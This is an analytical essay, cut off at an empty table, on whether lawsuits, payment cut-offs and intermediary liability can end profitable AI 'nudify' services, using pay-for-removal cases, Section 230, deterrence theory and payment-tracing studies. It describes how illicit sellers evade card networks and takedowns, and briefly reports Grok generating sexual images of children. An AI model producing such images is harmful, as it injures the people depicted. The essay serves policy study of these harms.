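# Can Liability Remove the Profit from AI-Enabled Harm?

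## Background: the businesses, how they are paid and who can be liable

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, whether by compensating the person harmed, paying a fine or going to prison. Lawmakers often use it to make a harmful trade unprofitable, on the theory that sellers will quit if lawsuits, fines and closed accounts cost them more than they earn. Between 2011 and 2018, a group of American websites became a test of that idea. They published arrest photographs or stolen nude pictures and charged the people shown to take them down, until lawmakers, prosecutors, card companies and Google moved against them. People who want to curb harmful uses of artificial intelligence now often cite the episode as proof that a harmful trade ends when its income stops. They are concerned mainly with "nudify" tools and, after those, scams. Nudify tools are websites, apps and bots that use AI to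 turn a photo of a clothed real person into a nude or sexual image.

### Who pays

Pay-for-removal means publishing damaging material about someone and then charging that person to take it down. Kevin Bollaert ran one such business in California. His site UGotPosted.com let users post nude pictures of other people, mostly former partners. According to the evidence in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Bollaert* (2016), many victims found their pictures there beside their full name, town and Facebook link, and got no answer when they wrote to the site. A link led them to ChangeMyReputation.com, which Bollaert also ran without telling them. There they could get a reply within minutes, offering to remove the pictures for about $250 through PayPal. Victims paid $30,147.73 in all. Bollaert also earned $800 or $900 a month from advertising at one point, and ten months at that rate would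 have come to less than a third of what the victims paid.

Mugshot sites ran the same business with arrest photographs, which are public records in most states. Some owners said they kept publishing the photos separate from charging to remove them. In the ABA Journal's *Hoist Your Mug*, a man who claimed to own more than 40 such sites said he made his living from advertising and had no stake in the service, linked above each photo, that offered to delete it for $99.

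In the nudify trade, the person who pays and the person harmed are different people. A user uploads a photograph and pays for an AI-generated picture of the same person naked. The result is nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person, genuine or synthetic, that are made or shared without consent. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 of these sites screen by screen in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and ten had terms of service that did not require the consent of the person in the photo. That person may never learn that the image exists. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) cites research in which such images damaged people's health, reputation and relationships even when any viewer could tell that they were synthetic.

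Who pays matters a great deal for enforcement. Six people who had paid Bollaert told the jury what they paid and why, and one of them called her $350 "the blackmail fee". Their payments left records, which a government auditor followed to his personal PayPal account. Another victim who hesitated was told that he could ask PayPal for a refund if the pictures stayed up, so Bollaert was using PayPal's complaints procedure as a sales guarantee. A nudify user who gets the picture he ordered has no reason to complain to his bank and good reason to avoid the police. The buyers who complain are those who paid and got nothing, so a site that reliably delivers abusive images may draw fewer bank complaints than one that cheats its customers. Scams are closer to pay-for-removal in this respect, because the victim is the one who pays.

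### How a nudify service earns its money

The seller, the person or company that runs the service and collects the money, usually starts by offering something free. Eight of the 20 sites in the Gibson study undressed a photo for free but blurred or watermarked the result. By then the user has uploaded the photo and seen that the tool works, and must pay for the clear version. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 sites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, found that the usual free allowance was one to five images.

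After that, users buy credits or a subscription. Credits are prepaid units sold in bundles and spent image by image, so the seller is paid before doing the work and keeps the money if the buyer never comes back. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, written for the research firm Graphika, found that some sites call credits "gems" or "desires". A subscription brings in the same amount every month regardless of use, and more expensive tiers add speed, better quality or watermark removal. Single images cost well under a dollar on most sites, so the business depends on volume and repeat customers.

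The services need advertising to sell in volume, and affiliates do much of it. An affiliate posts a personal link to the service and earns a share of whatever the people who follow it spend. Gibson and colleagues found affiliate programmes at eight of the 20 sites, with shares of 25% to 50% where the site disclosed them. On a $20 sale at 40%, the affiliate gets $8 and the seller keeps $12 before fees. The seller pays nothing for links that bring in no sales. One service claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at shares of up to 40%. Patane could not verify the figure, but if it is true, affiliates brought that service at least $6.5 million in sales. Some sites also give ordinary users two or three free credits for each new customer they bring in.

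These rewards turn customers into promoters, and the promotion seems to depend on them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked mentions of nudify apps on Reddit and found a referral link in two-thirds of the posts in its filtered sample, 2,456 posts in all. In October 2025, the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and take back credits. Mentions of it then dropped sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints from users about lost credits. This is decent evidence that cutting a reward cuts the advertising it paid for. But the study counted posts, and the same people may have kept making images or moved to promoting another app. Most of the ten busiest promoters were already sharing links to more than one.

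### One card payment, step by step

Suppose a user buys $10 of credits on a nudify site with a Visa card. He types the card number into a page run by a processor, a company that links the seller to the banking system. The processor passes the request to the seller's bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer sends it over the card network, here Visa, to the bank that issued the buyer's card, which approves or declines it within seconds. Over the following days, the buyer's bank pays the acquirer through the network, the companies take their fees, and the acquirer credits the seller. These companies make up the payment chain.

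Any of these businesses can refuse, but some refusals block more sales than others. The buyer's bank can decline one payment, or every payment its customers try to make to that seller, but customers of other banks can still buy. If the processor or the acquirer turns the seller away or closes its account, no card works on the site until the seller finds a replacement. Visa has no contract with the seller, but it makes rules for the banks and can fine an acquirer or require it to drop a seller. Mastercard keeps a list of sellers that acquirers have dropped for cause. Other acquirers check it before they open an account, so a seller who loses an account under its real name will struggle to get another.

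If the buyer disputes the charge, his bank can refund him and reverse the payment through the network (a chargeback). The acquirer has to return the money and takes it from the seller. If the seller has emptied the account and disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss, unless its contract passes that loss to the processor. Acquirers therefore watch dispute rates closely and hold back part of the revenue of merchants they think risky. These safeguards work far better when a business's victims are the people paying it than when its customers are satisfied. They also apply only to card payments. A cryptocurrency payment has no issuing bank to decline it and no chargeback, and 17 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined accepted cryptocurrency.

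### Kinds of liability

Criminal liability means prosecution by the state and, on conviction, a fine or prison. A California jury convicted Bollaert of extortion and of unlawfully using other people's identifying information. He argued that he had threatened nobody and only offered a service to people who wrote to him. The appeal court held that the design of his two sites was itself a threat, because anyone sent from one to the other could infer that the pictures would stay up unless they paid. The trial judge sentenced him to 18 years in jail, then changed that to eight in custody and ten under supervision. According to the ABA Journal's *Revenge porn website operator has his sentence reduced by judge*, the change cut his minimum time behind bars from nine years to four.

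Civil damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the person harmed. In 2017, reporters for the Pew Charitable Trusts wrote that Illinois bars mugshot sites from charging for removal and allows damages of $1,000. One such claim barely covers a lawyer's time, but a class action joining thousands of them could cost a site millions. Lawyers told the reporters that several cases had stalled, some because the court would not certify a class and others because the law firm doubted it would collect much money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay an award or is beyond the court's reach, and damages do little to deter such a seller.

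A regulator can fine a business even if no victim comes forward. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a service up to £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Since July 2025, sites that host pornography have had to check their users' ages. The large maximum fine has evidently not made most nudify sites comply. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that only two of the 163 it could open from the UK on 1 April 2026 checked ages.

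Each of these can fall on the seller or on someone else. Bollaert was held responsible for his own conduct, which is an example of seller liability. Intermediary liability places legal responsibility on a company the seller depends on but does not own, such as a card network, app store, advertising platform or web host, for harm done by those who use its service. Users can be defendants too. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is being sued over sexual images of children that Grok produced, and in July 2026 it sued one of its users over the same problem, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

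### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 statute, limits intermediary liability in American law. Its basic rule is that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of content that someone else provided. In the leading early case, Zeran v. America Online (1997), a man sued AOL for being slow to remove defamatory messages that a stranger had posted about him. The court dismissed the claim because deciding what to publish or withdraw is a publisher's role, and someone else had provided the messages. Courts have since applied the rule to web hosts as well as to sites that carry posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). The statute also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so American intermediaries have usually faced little legal risk whether they left harmful content up or took it down.

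The most important exception to Section 230 here is for federal criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* provides that nothing in the section impairs the enforcement of any "Federal criminal statute". Federal prosecutors can therefore charge a website, its owner or its host without facing a Section 230 defence. State prosecutors have no such exemption and can enforce only state laws that are consistent with Section 230, so Bollaert, whom California charged under its own penal code, could raise the defence.

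Bollaert lost Section 230 protection because it covers only content that others provide. A service that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider itself, and courts ask whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Bollaert's site would not accept a picture until the user had entered the victim's full name, age, location and Facebook link. The appeal court held that he had helped to develop the invasion of privacy by demanding the details that caused it. It contrasted him with the operator of an online tabloid, who kept his protection even though he chose which submissions to run and added his own comments, because he never required users to post anything unlawful. The court had already upheld the convictions based on Bollaert's intent to defraud, so the Section 230 ruling was a second ground for upholding them.

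A nudify seller seems to be in a weak position under the same test. The user supplies a photo of a clothed woman, and the seller's software adds the nudity, which is what makes the image abusive. Companies that serve the seller are in a different position. For example, a web host that stores the site without knowing what it does is much more like AOL than Bollaert.

The defence has also become more expensive to use. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, ruled in California v. Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230. Cope (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to*, called the decision misguided because large and small services will now have to fight long lawsuits over what their users post. Techdirt's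 *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same criticism. The ruling helps those who want to put pressure on intermediaries, because a company may settle or drop a doubtful customer to avoid a case it would eventually have won.

### Profit, sellers and harm

The question is whether lawsuits, payment cut-offs, intermediary liability and delisting (the removal of a service from app stores, search results or advertising systems) can make selling AI misuse unprofitable, whether the sellers then stop, and whether fewer people are harmed. Any of these can happen without the others. A mugshot site that obeyed a ban on removal fees lost that income, but it could keep the photos up and earn money from advertising, and the people shown could no longer pay to have their photos removed.

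Harm can also continue after a seller disappears, because the activity can move to another site, seller, country or payment method, which is called displacement. Many nudify operators run several domains at once, so losing one may not affect them much. Customers can also do without a seller. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can copy, alter and run outside its maker's control. Some users of the message board 4chan also make these images on request to win other users' admiration.

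Harm can also fall while the seller stays in business. One Texas student told the Pew reporters that his mugshot was among the top results for his name, and that recruiters who had seemed interested gave the internship to someone else. If search engines had ranked the page far lower, he would have been spared much of that harm, even if the site had kept the photo and gone on earning money.

Measuring profit, whether sellers have left, and harm requires different evidence for each. Payment records and commission rates are evidence of profit. Finding out whether sellers have left requires tracing the operators, because many dead domains belong to owners who have moved to new ones. Harm is the hardest to measure. The 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, but many visitors buy nothing,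 some make hundreds of images, and the figure leaves out everyone who runs a model at home.

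## The view that cutting off the money ends the business

Some people conclude from the pay-for-removal episode that people who sell AI misuse do it for profit and will stop when the profit stops. They argue that sellers depend on a few intermediaries to collect money, above all the card networks and the banks that use them. Those companies lose little by refusing a seller, and a seller who loses an account will struggle to replace it because new accounts are scarce, slow to get or expensive. If all of this is true, a bank can stop a seller by closing his account, and nobody has to find him, win a case against him or collect damages.

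Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. A seller with ten willing banks loses little when one drops him, and refusing such sellers is expensive for a bank if it has to inspect every customer's website to find them. The strongest support for the view comes from research that traced payments in other illegal online trades.

### Who holds the view

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, has sued the operators of 22 nudify tools. In an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), published as *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, he said victims have almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to work out which website made an image. He wants technology companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" to do more. TechSpot reported that in 2026 he told Apple and Google to stop processing payments for the developers of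 nudify apps. State attorneys general made a similar request of card networks and digital wallets in August 2025, according to Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* (2025). Chiu and the attorneys general both treat payments as a weak point in the trade, though neither relies only on cutting them off.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists 11 kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, and payment processors are only one of them. The others include training datasets, search engines and app stores. The case for starting with payments comes mostly from computer scientists who study the economics of online crime, among them Damon McCoy and Stefan Savage. They argue that a criminal business can replace most of what it uses within minutes, but not its bank.

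### Raising the penalty or cutting the profit

The economic theory behind the view is older than the web. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated an offender as someone who compares what he expects to gain from a crime with what he could get by other means. In his model, an offender with income Y from the crime, a probability p of conviction and a punishment f (with prison converted into its equivalent in money) has an expected utility of

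EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction he gets from a given income. If he cares only about average income, this reduces to a simple rule: the crime pays as long as the gain is larger than p × f. A government can therefore deter him by catching offenders more often or by punishing them more heavily. Heavier punishment is usually cheaper, because a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, while catching more people takes police and courts.

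An invented example shows where this view fails for online sellers. Suppose a nudify site gets 1,000,000 visits a month, 1% of visitors buy, and each buyer pays $10. Its monthly revenue is $100,000. It spends $25,000 on fixed costs, such as servers and staff, and $15,000 on costs that rise with sales, such as processing fees and affiliates' commissions. The owner makes $60,000 a month.

If the chance of being caught in any month is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $3 million (the $60,000 monthly profit divided by 0.02) to make the crime unprofitable. At a 10% chance, it has to exceed $600,000. But a court can take only the assets it can reach. If an owner has $200,000 within reach, a $3 million fine deters him no more than a $300,000 one, and neither deters him unless his chance of being caught is above 30% a month. Prison would frighten him more, but only if he lives where the authorities will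 arrest him.

A payment cut-off reduces the gain side of the comparison. Each $10 sale leaves the site $8.50 after the costs that scale with sales, so it needs about $29,400 of sales a month to cover its fixed costs. A cut-off therefore ends the profit only if it stops about 71% of sales. If it stops half of them, the owner still makes $17,500 a month. Stopping 71% of sales is hard, but the calculation doesn't depend on knowing who the owner is, where he lives or what he owns.

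### When to enlist a gatekeeper

Banks and card networks can refuse sellers, but they will not necessarily do so. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) took up the question of whether the law should make them, asking when it makes sense to penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries but could have prevented it. He called this "gatekeeper liability" where they could disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate.

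Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions and applies them to the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- Gatekeepers do not already have enough private reason to stop it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers him.
- Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

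Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, for example when a gatekeeper's new duties sour its dealings with honest customers.

Nudify sellers seem to meet the condition about penalties whenever they are anonymous or judgment-proof, as the invented owner's $200,000 suggests. Payment companies also have little private incentive to drop these sellers, because satisfied buyers do not dispute charges and risky merchants pay high fees. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) report in *Priceless* that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales for card processing, while a processor specialising in high-risk clients might take 10% or more.

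The cost of detection depends on how much the law expects of a gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch over a client during a long relationship. A payment processor that closes the accounts of nudify sites on a list acts as a bouncer and spends little. A processor that had to check every photo-editing app for a hidden undressing feature would be closer to a chaperone and would spend far more.

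MacCarthy (2010), writing on payment companies and online liability, describes a related argument for relying on intermediaries. Governments struggle to find wrongdoers online, while intermediaries can monitor their own systems, so some scholars call them the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. But enlisting the cheapest company can still fail if sellers can move to another. Zittrain saw this problem in file-sharing, where newer networks had no central service to sue or shut down. The condition about reliability therefore most needs evidence, and researchers studying spam looked for it.

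### Thirteen banks

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the seller's bank account. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites behind them, concentrating on medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these sites belonged to affiliate programmes, which ran the shops and took the payments; the spammers were their affiliates. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and worked with the bank that had issued their cards to learn which banks received the money on the sellers' behalf.

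All 76 purchases the researchers could trace went through 13 banks. When they weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled payments for over 60%. The weighting assumes that all the sites in a programme use the same bank, which the purchases supported with two small exceptions.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost under a dollar, and there were thousands of web hosts to choose from. A new merchant account took days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no provider that would open a working one in less than five days. The researchers kept making purchases for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same banks, and most of those that moved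 went to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, also in Azerbaijan, and three large pharmacy programmes moved to it.

This is good evidence that replacements were scarce in 2010 and 2011. It does not show what would have happened if a bank had closed the accounts, because nobody in the study tried to close any. Levchenko and colleagues thought that pressing foreign banks one by one would be slow, partly because the goods might be legal in those banks' countries. They proposed instead that American banks that issue cards refuse certain types of online payment to a list of foreign banks. A few test purchases would keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. They expected political difficulties but noted that American card issuers already blocked some online gambling payments.

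### What complaints did to the sellers

McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the spam study, soon had a chance to test the idea. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on risky merchants and raised its fines. Brand owners also began making test purchases from sites that sold fakes and complaining to the card networks, which would then trace the acquirer and press it to act. Over about two years, the researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They combined these with records of roughly 170 complaints to see what happened to an account after a complaint.

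Accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked where each programme took its next payment, comparing 48 accounts that drew complaints with 185 that disappeared without one.

| What happened to the next order | Account had a complaint | Account had no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 46% |
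| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another but did much less to put them out of business, since the share of programmes that took no further payment was almost the same with and without complaints. The two trades differed, however. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further successful order, against 8 of 44 without. Pharmacies that drew complaints were, if anything, slightly less likely to lose their payments altogether, at 4 of 32 against 26 of 141. The numbers are small, and some sellers refused orders because they suspected a test purchase.

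Changing banks is still expensive for merchants. Acquirers commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a merchant that is forced out may lose all the money held, in many cases more than $1 million. Pharmacies that tried to screen out test buyers also lost real ones. After one programme began asking new customers for photo ID, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

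The software trade did worse because one large manufacturer pursued every programme it could find, and then each new account the programmes opened. The campaign began in November 2011. Within weeks an affiliate claimed on a Russian-speaking forum that all the pirated-software programmes had closed, but two had stopped selling the manufacturer's products and kept their banks. Others tried Bitcoin and PayPal without much success, or ran payments through unlikely businesses, including a Spanish car rental agency. The researchers' purchases ended around July 2012, roughly eight months into the campaign, so they cannot show whether the trade recovered later.

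The pharmacies instead turned to false payment codes. In 2010, close to 90% of their payments carried the correct code for medicines, which made them easy for a bank to spot. After Visa singled out those codes, almost half of the payments over an eight-month period carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. In the last two months of the study, the share was closer to 70%. False codes would also weaken any blacklist that relied on the type of sale.

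The software campaign is the strongest example in favour of cutting off the money, but it depended on complainants with a budget and a commercial reason to keep going. The card networks acted on complaints from brand owners because only a brand owner could say with authority that the goods were unauthorised. A woman whose photograph goes through a nudify site usually does not know which site it was and has no staff to make test purchases every month, so somebody else would have to identify the site and make the purchases for her.

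### PayPal and the denial-of-service sites

Pharmacies could afford to deal with banks directly, but smaller sellers often cannot. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) examines a trade with many small sellers. Booters are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Subscriptions mostly cost between $10 and $300 a month. One booter whose records leaked had earned an average of $2,079 a month, 99.4% of it through PayPal. Based on other illegal trades, the paper estimates that a dedicated card account would have cost such a business $25,000 to $50,000.

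The researchers tracked 23 stable booters for about six weeks in spring 2014, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which froze them along with the money inside. Before the reports, 70% to 80% of the booters could take PayPal on a typical day. That share fell to around 50% within a day or two, then to about 10%, and afterwards moved between 10% and 30%. The average life of an account fell from just over a week to three or four days. Seven of the 23 booters closed, at least one of them blaming PayPal on its front page, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

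One booter got through 22 PayPal accounts after the reports began, and others started hiding their web addresses from PayPal or taking payment only through support tickets, which made their accounts harder to find. Karami and colleagues concluded that the method needs constant monitoring. The figures cover only the period when the researchers were sending reports, so they do not show how quickly the booters would have gone back to PayPal if the reports had stopped.

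At two booters that took PayPal, 15% and 23% of registered users became paying customers. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% did, and 42 of its 225 support tickets came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal. But Lizard Stresser's numbers cover only its first two weeks, after heavy press coverage that probably brought in many people who were just curious, so the gap probably overstates the effect of accepting only Bitcoin.

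### If cryptocurrency brings back some of the sales

To apply these results to the invented example, suppose the banks stop every card payment to the nudify site, but half of the lost customers pay in cryptocurrency instead. The site now sells $50,000 a month. Costs that scale with sales fall to $7,500, fixed costs stay at $25,000, and the owner still makes $17,500. No card cut-off can end his profit under these conditions, because it can remove at most half of his sales and would need to remove 71%. A total cut-off works only if cryptocurrency brings back less than about 29% of the lost card sales.

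If the site's customers behaved like Lizard Stresser's, it would keep at most about 13% of its sales and lose around $14,000 a month, which would close it. But buyers were probably much less used to cryptocurrency in 2014 than they are now, so I would not rely on the 13% figure for a site that already accepts cryptocurrency.

The seller might also get another card account. Suppose this takes two weeks and costs $50,000, the top of the range that Karami and colleagues give, and he takes no payments in the meantime. In a month with a cut-off, he sells half as much as usual, pays for the new account and loses $32,500. In a month without one, he makes $60,000. With one cut-off every two months, he makes $27,500 over the two months, or about $12,500 if the old bank also keeps 10% of his sales. With a cut-off every month, he loses money. Accounts in the McCoy study usually disappeared within 30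 days of a complaint, so monthly cut-offs are only just achievable, and somebody would have to find and report each new account almost as soon as it opened.

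## The view that sellers adapt and abuse continues without them

Sceptics doubt that lawsuits and closed accounts will do much about nudify tools, for two independent reasons. They expect sellers to survive enforcement by hiding, moving or changing names. They also think that people make many of the images without buying anything, so the abuse would continue even if every seller closed. Most of these sceptics are researchers who have mapped the trade, and they do not oppose payment cut-offs. *It Takes a Forum* recommends stricter regulation of payment processors, but argues that pressure at any single point is unlikely to be enough.

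### Owners with little to lose

The hypothetical nudify owner had only $200,000 that a court could reach, so fines above that amount did not deter him further. Shavell (1986) worked out the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In his example, someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause a $100,000 loss will treat it exactly like a $30,000 loss.

Suppose an activity is worth b to a person who cares only about his average income, precautions cost x, and the chance of causing a loss l is p. He should go ahead only if b is larger than x + p × l. But if his assets, y, are smaller than the loss, he will go ahead whenever b is larger than x + p × y. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 in assets has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. If he takes no precautions, he will do anything that earns him more than $3,000, although it costs other people $10,000 on average. Similarly,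 an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage.

Shavell's model is about accidents, whereas a nudify site harms someone with almost every order. Its owner cannot predict whether anyone will sue him. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a defendant who cannot pay from one whom nobody sues. If only one victim in ten sues, punitive damages of ten times the loss can restore the deterrent, but not against a defendant who has nothing left after the first $30,000. Some defendants also hide their assets. A nudify seller may be both hard to find and short of money that a court can reach.

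Shavell considered several remedies. A government can require people to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of money before they start a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) found that these requirements may improve decisions but can also shut out people with few assets. Neither suits a business that opens anonymously and without asking permission. Prison can deter people who have nothing to lose financially, but it is costly to impose. The remaining remedy is to extend liability to someone else who has assets and can control what the wrongdoer does, as in Kraakman's gatekeeper liability. The judgment-proof problem is therefore an objection only to relying on damages from sellers. To doubt intermediary liability as well, a sceptic has to show that sellers can get round the intermediaries.

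### Hidden names and spare sites

Nudify sellers seem well prepared to move. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that privacy services hid the registered owner of 144 of the 181 domains it examined. It could identify only 14 companies behind the sites, in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered only in a country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had a company in England, with a residential address in Norwich, and another in Belize, while its terms of service were governed by Estonian law. One entity collected the customers' money and another provided the service, so a court order against one would not automatically bind the other.

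The researchers examined 28 of the sites by hand. They compared site icons and found at least 12 groups of domains, each probably run by a single operator. An operator with several sites can send customers from a lost site to the next one. It can also put the old site back up quickly, because domains are cheap and the web software is standard. Some nudify bots on Telegram, the messaging service, link to a backup and tell users what to do if Telegram removes the bot.

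This concentration also helps enforcers. If one person runs six sites, finding that person could close all six, and a bank that recognised the group could refuse them together. A seller with a spare domain still needs a new merchant account, which the spam and pharmacy sellers found much harder to replace. The evidence on hidden ownership therefore helps more to explain why lawsuits and site takedowns fail than to predict what happens when payments stop.

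### Why closing some sellers can enrich the rest

When enforcement closes only some sellers, their customers can move to the others. Suppose ten sites have the same number of customers and the authorities close three. If 60% of the closed sites' customers move to the other seven, each of those gains about 26% more customers. With the costs of the invented site in the earlier profit example, each remaining site's profit would rise by more than a third. The whole trade would still have 12% fewer customers, so partial enforcement can reduce abuse while making the surviving sellers more profitable.

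Higher profits may then attract new sellers to replace the three that closed. But the remaining sellers also face more risk, and some may leave after seeing three competitors shut down. Which effect is stronger depends on whether sellers expect enforcement to continue.

Reddit posts collected by *It Takes a Forum* show how customers switch apps. In an October 2025 thread, a user asked what had happened to a nudify app on Telegram that he could no longer open. Someone else complained of losing unused credits and hoped the app would come back, as another app used to do after takedowns. A third user offered an alternative, with a referral link. Switching is easy for people who already know several apps, and 27% of the 1,543 Reddit users in the study who mentioned a nudify app posted links to more than one. This evidence doesn't show how much the surviving apps earned, and customers who have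 lost prepaid credits may be slower to buy more.

### Models that people share for nothing

Closing sellers has no direct effect on people who make the images themselves. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied Civitai, a website where users share image-making models. Most of the files they counted were LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a general open-weight model to reproduce one person's appearance. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all for making lifelike pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024.

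Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of 2,083 models of real people examined more closely on Civitai and a second host, Hugging Face, 96% were of women.

It is unclear how many of these models people used for sexual pictures. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had the tags "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people at the time, so uploaders had reason to leave such tags off. Download numbers do not measure the number of abusive images either, since one person might download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it.

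Makers of "Celebrity" models earned very little on Civitai. Users could tip them, but the tips came to roughly $1,500 in total, or about four cents per model. Makers may have earned something elsewhere, but it seems unlikely that many made the models for the tips. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media that Ding and colleagues cite. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban may have removed most of the collection from public view. But anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, and 4chan users shared such files through file-sharing services and private groups. *It Takes a Forum* reports a short rise in 4chan posts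 about these resources in July and August 2025, and suggests that the ban may have moved activity there. Its data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't show whether activity was lower before it.

### How the volunteers work

The same study gives the most detailed account of people who make these images without a commercial service. Its researchers collected 282,154 comments from 4chan threads on the subject. They labelled 400 posts by hand and the rest with software. The software recognised roles fairly well but actions less well, mostly because it missed some, so the counts are probably too low.

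"Genners" make and share images, and they wrote about 81,000 posts. "Socialisers" discuss and react, and they wrote most of the posts. "Requesters" ask for pictures or help, and "educators" answer questions and share guides. "Veterans" are long-standing members, some of whom steer others to private groups. "Promoters", who advertise commercial apps in exchange for credits, were mostly on Reddit. The 4chan users looked down on the apps. Of the reactions to links to them, 30% were negative, while about 90% of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive.

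The guides linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and no men, and included instructions for making more. Educators wrote only 1.3% of the posts but seem to have had more influence than their share of posts. Among users who posted under a name, 71 started in another role and later began sharing images of their own, and 40 of those had dealt with an educator first. This does not prove that the teaching made the difference, because named users wrote only about 4% of the posts, and people already determined to learn would have been the most likely to seek out an educator.

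These volunteers provided little service to strangers. Users asked for a picture 17,702 times, and the researchers found only 62 requests that got one in reply, though the software may have missed some replies and others may have been sent by private message elsewhere. Someone who came to 4chan for a free replacement for a nudify site would probably have left without one unless he was willing to learn to make the images himself.

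### What the users want

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked at motives in 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms, written between December 2025 and early March 2026. One motive was sexual gratification, often involving someone the user knew. Forty-five posts referred to "my girlfriend" and 30 to "my ex". Other users wanted to humiliate or punish someone. One asked for images of a teacher so as to endanger her job, and another wanted to put a fake nude of a woman into her own group chat while she was in a fragile state. On X, people posted their requests under women's own photographs, where the women could see them. The researchers took this to mean that the posters wanted to frighten and control the women.

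The people who answered requests on 4chan had a different reward, the approval of other users, who called them "wizards" and "master". Some of them said they did it for that approval, and a few posted Patreon pages or other ways to pay them. The Institute selected posts by keyword and read a portion of them closely, so its study can show which motives exist but not how common each one is. The study also misses people who buy an image privately and never write about it.

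A user's motive does not determine whether he pays. A man who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend may well buy the picture from a website, and he will not get it if every website closes and he cannot make it himself. People who make images for status are a bigger problem for the payment strategy, because they can keep making them for others with no income to cut off.

The links posted on each platform suggest where payment cut-offs would apply. The Institute collected about 6,000 links from 148 Telegram channels, groups and bots, and most led to open-source AI tools or technology news. Links on 4chan also led mainly to guides and free software, but on X the researchers found 5,745 links to commercial nudify sites. They concluded that measures targeting payments would largely miss the open-source route. However, Telegram also hosted at least 36 nudify bots, many of which charge their users.

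### Acting on the whole chain

If sellers can move and some makers need no seller, one response is to target every technology that helps either group. Ding and colleagues compare present efforts to whack-a-mole, in which one app or image disappears and another takes its place. They argue that laws, lawsuits and company policies each address a different technology, often in inconsistent terms, which makes them hard to compare or combine. Their map sorts the 11 technologies by what each contributes.

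| Role | Technologies |
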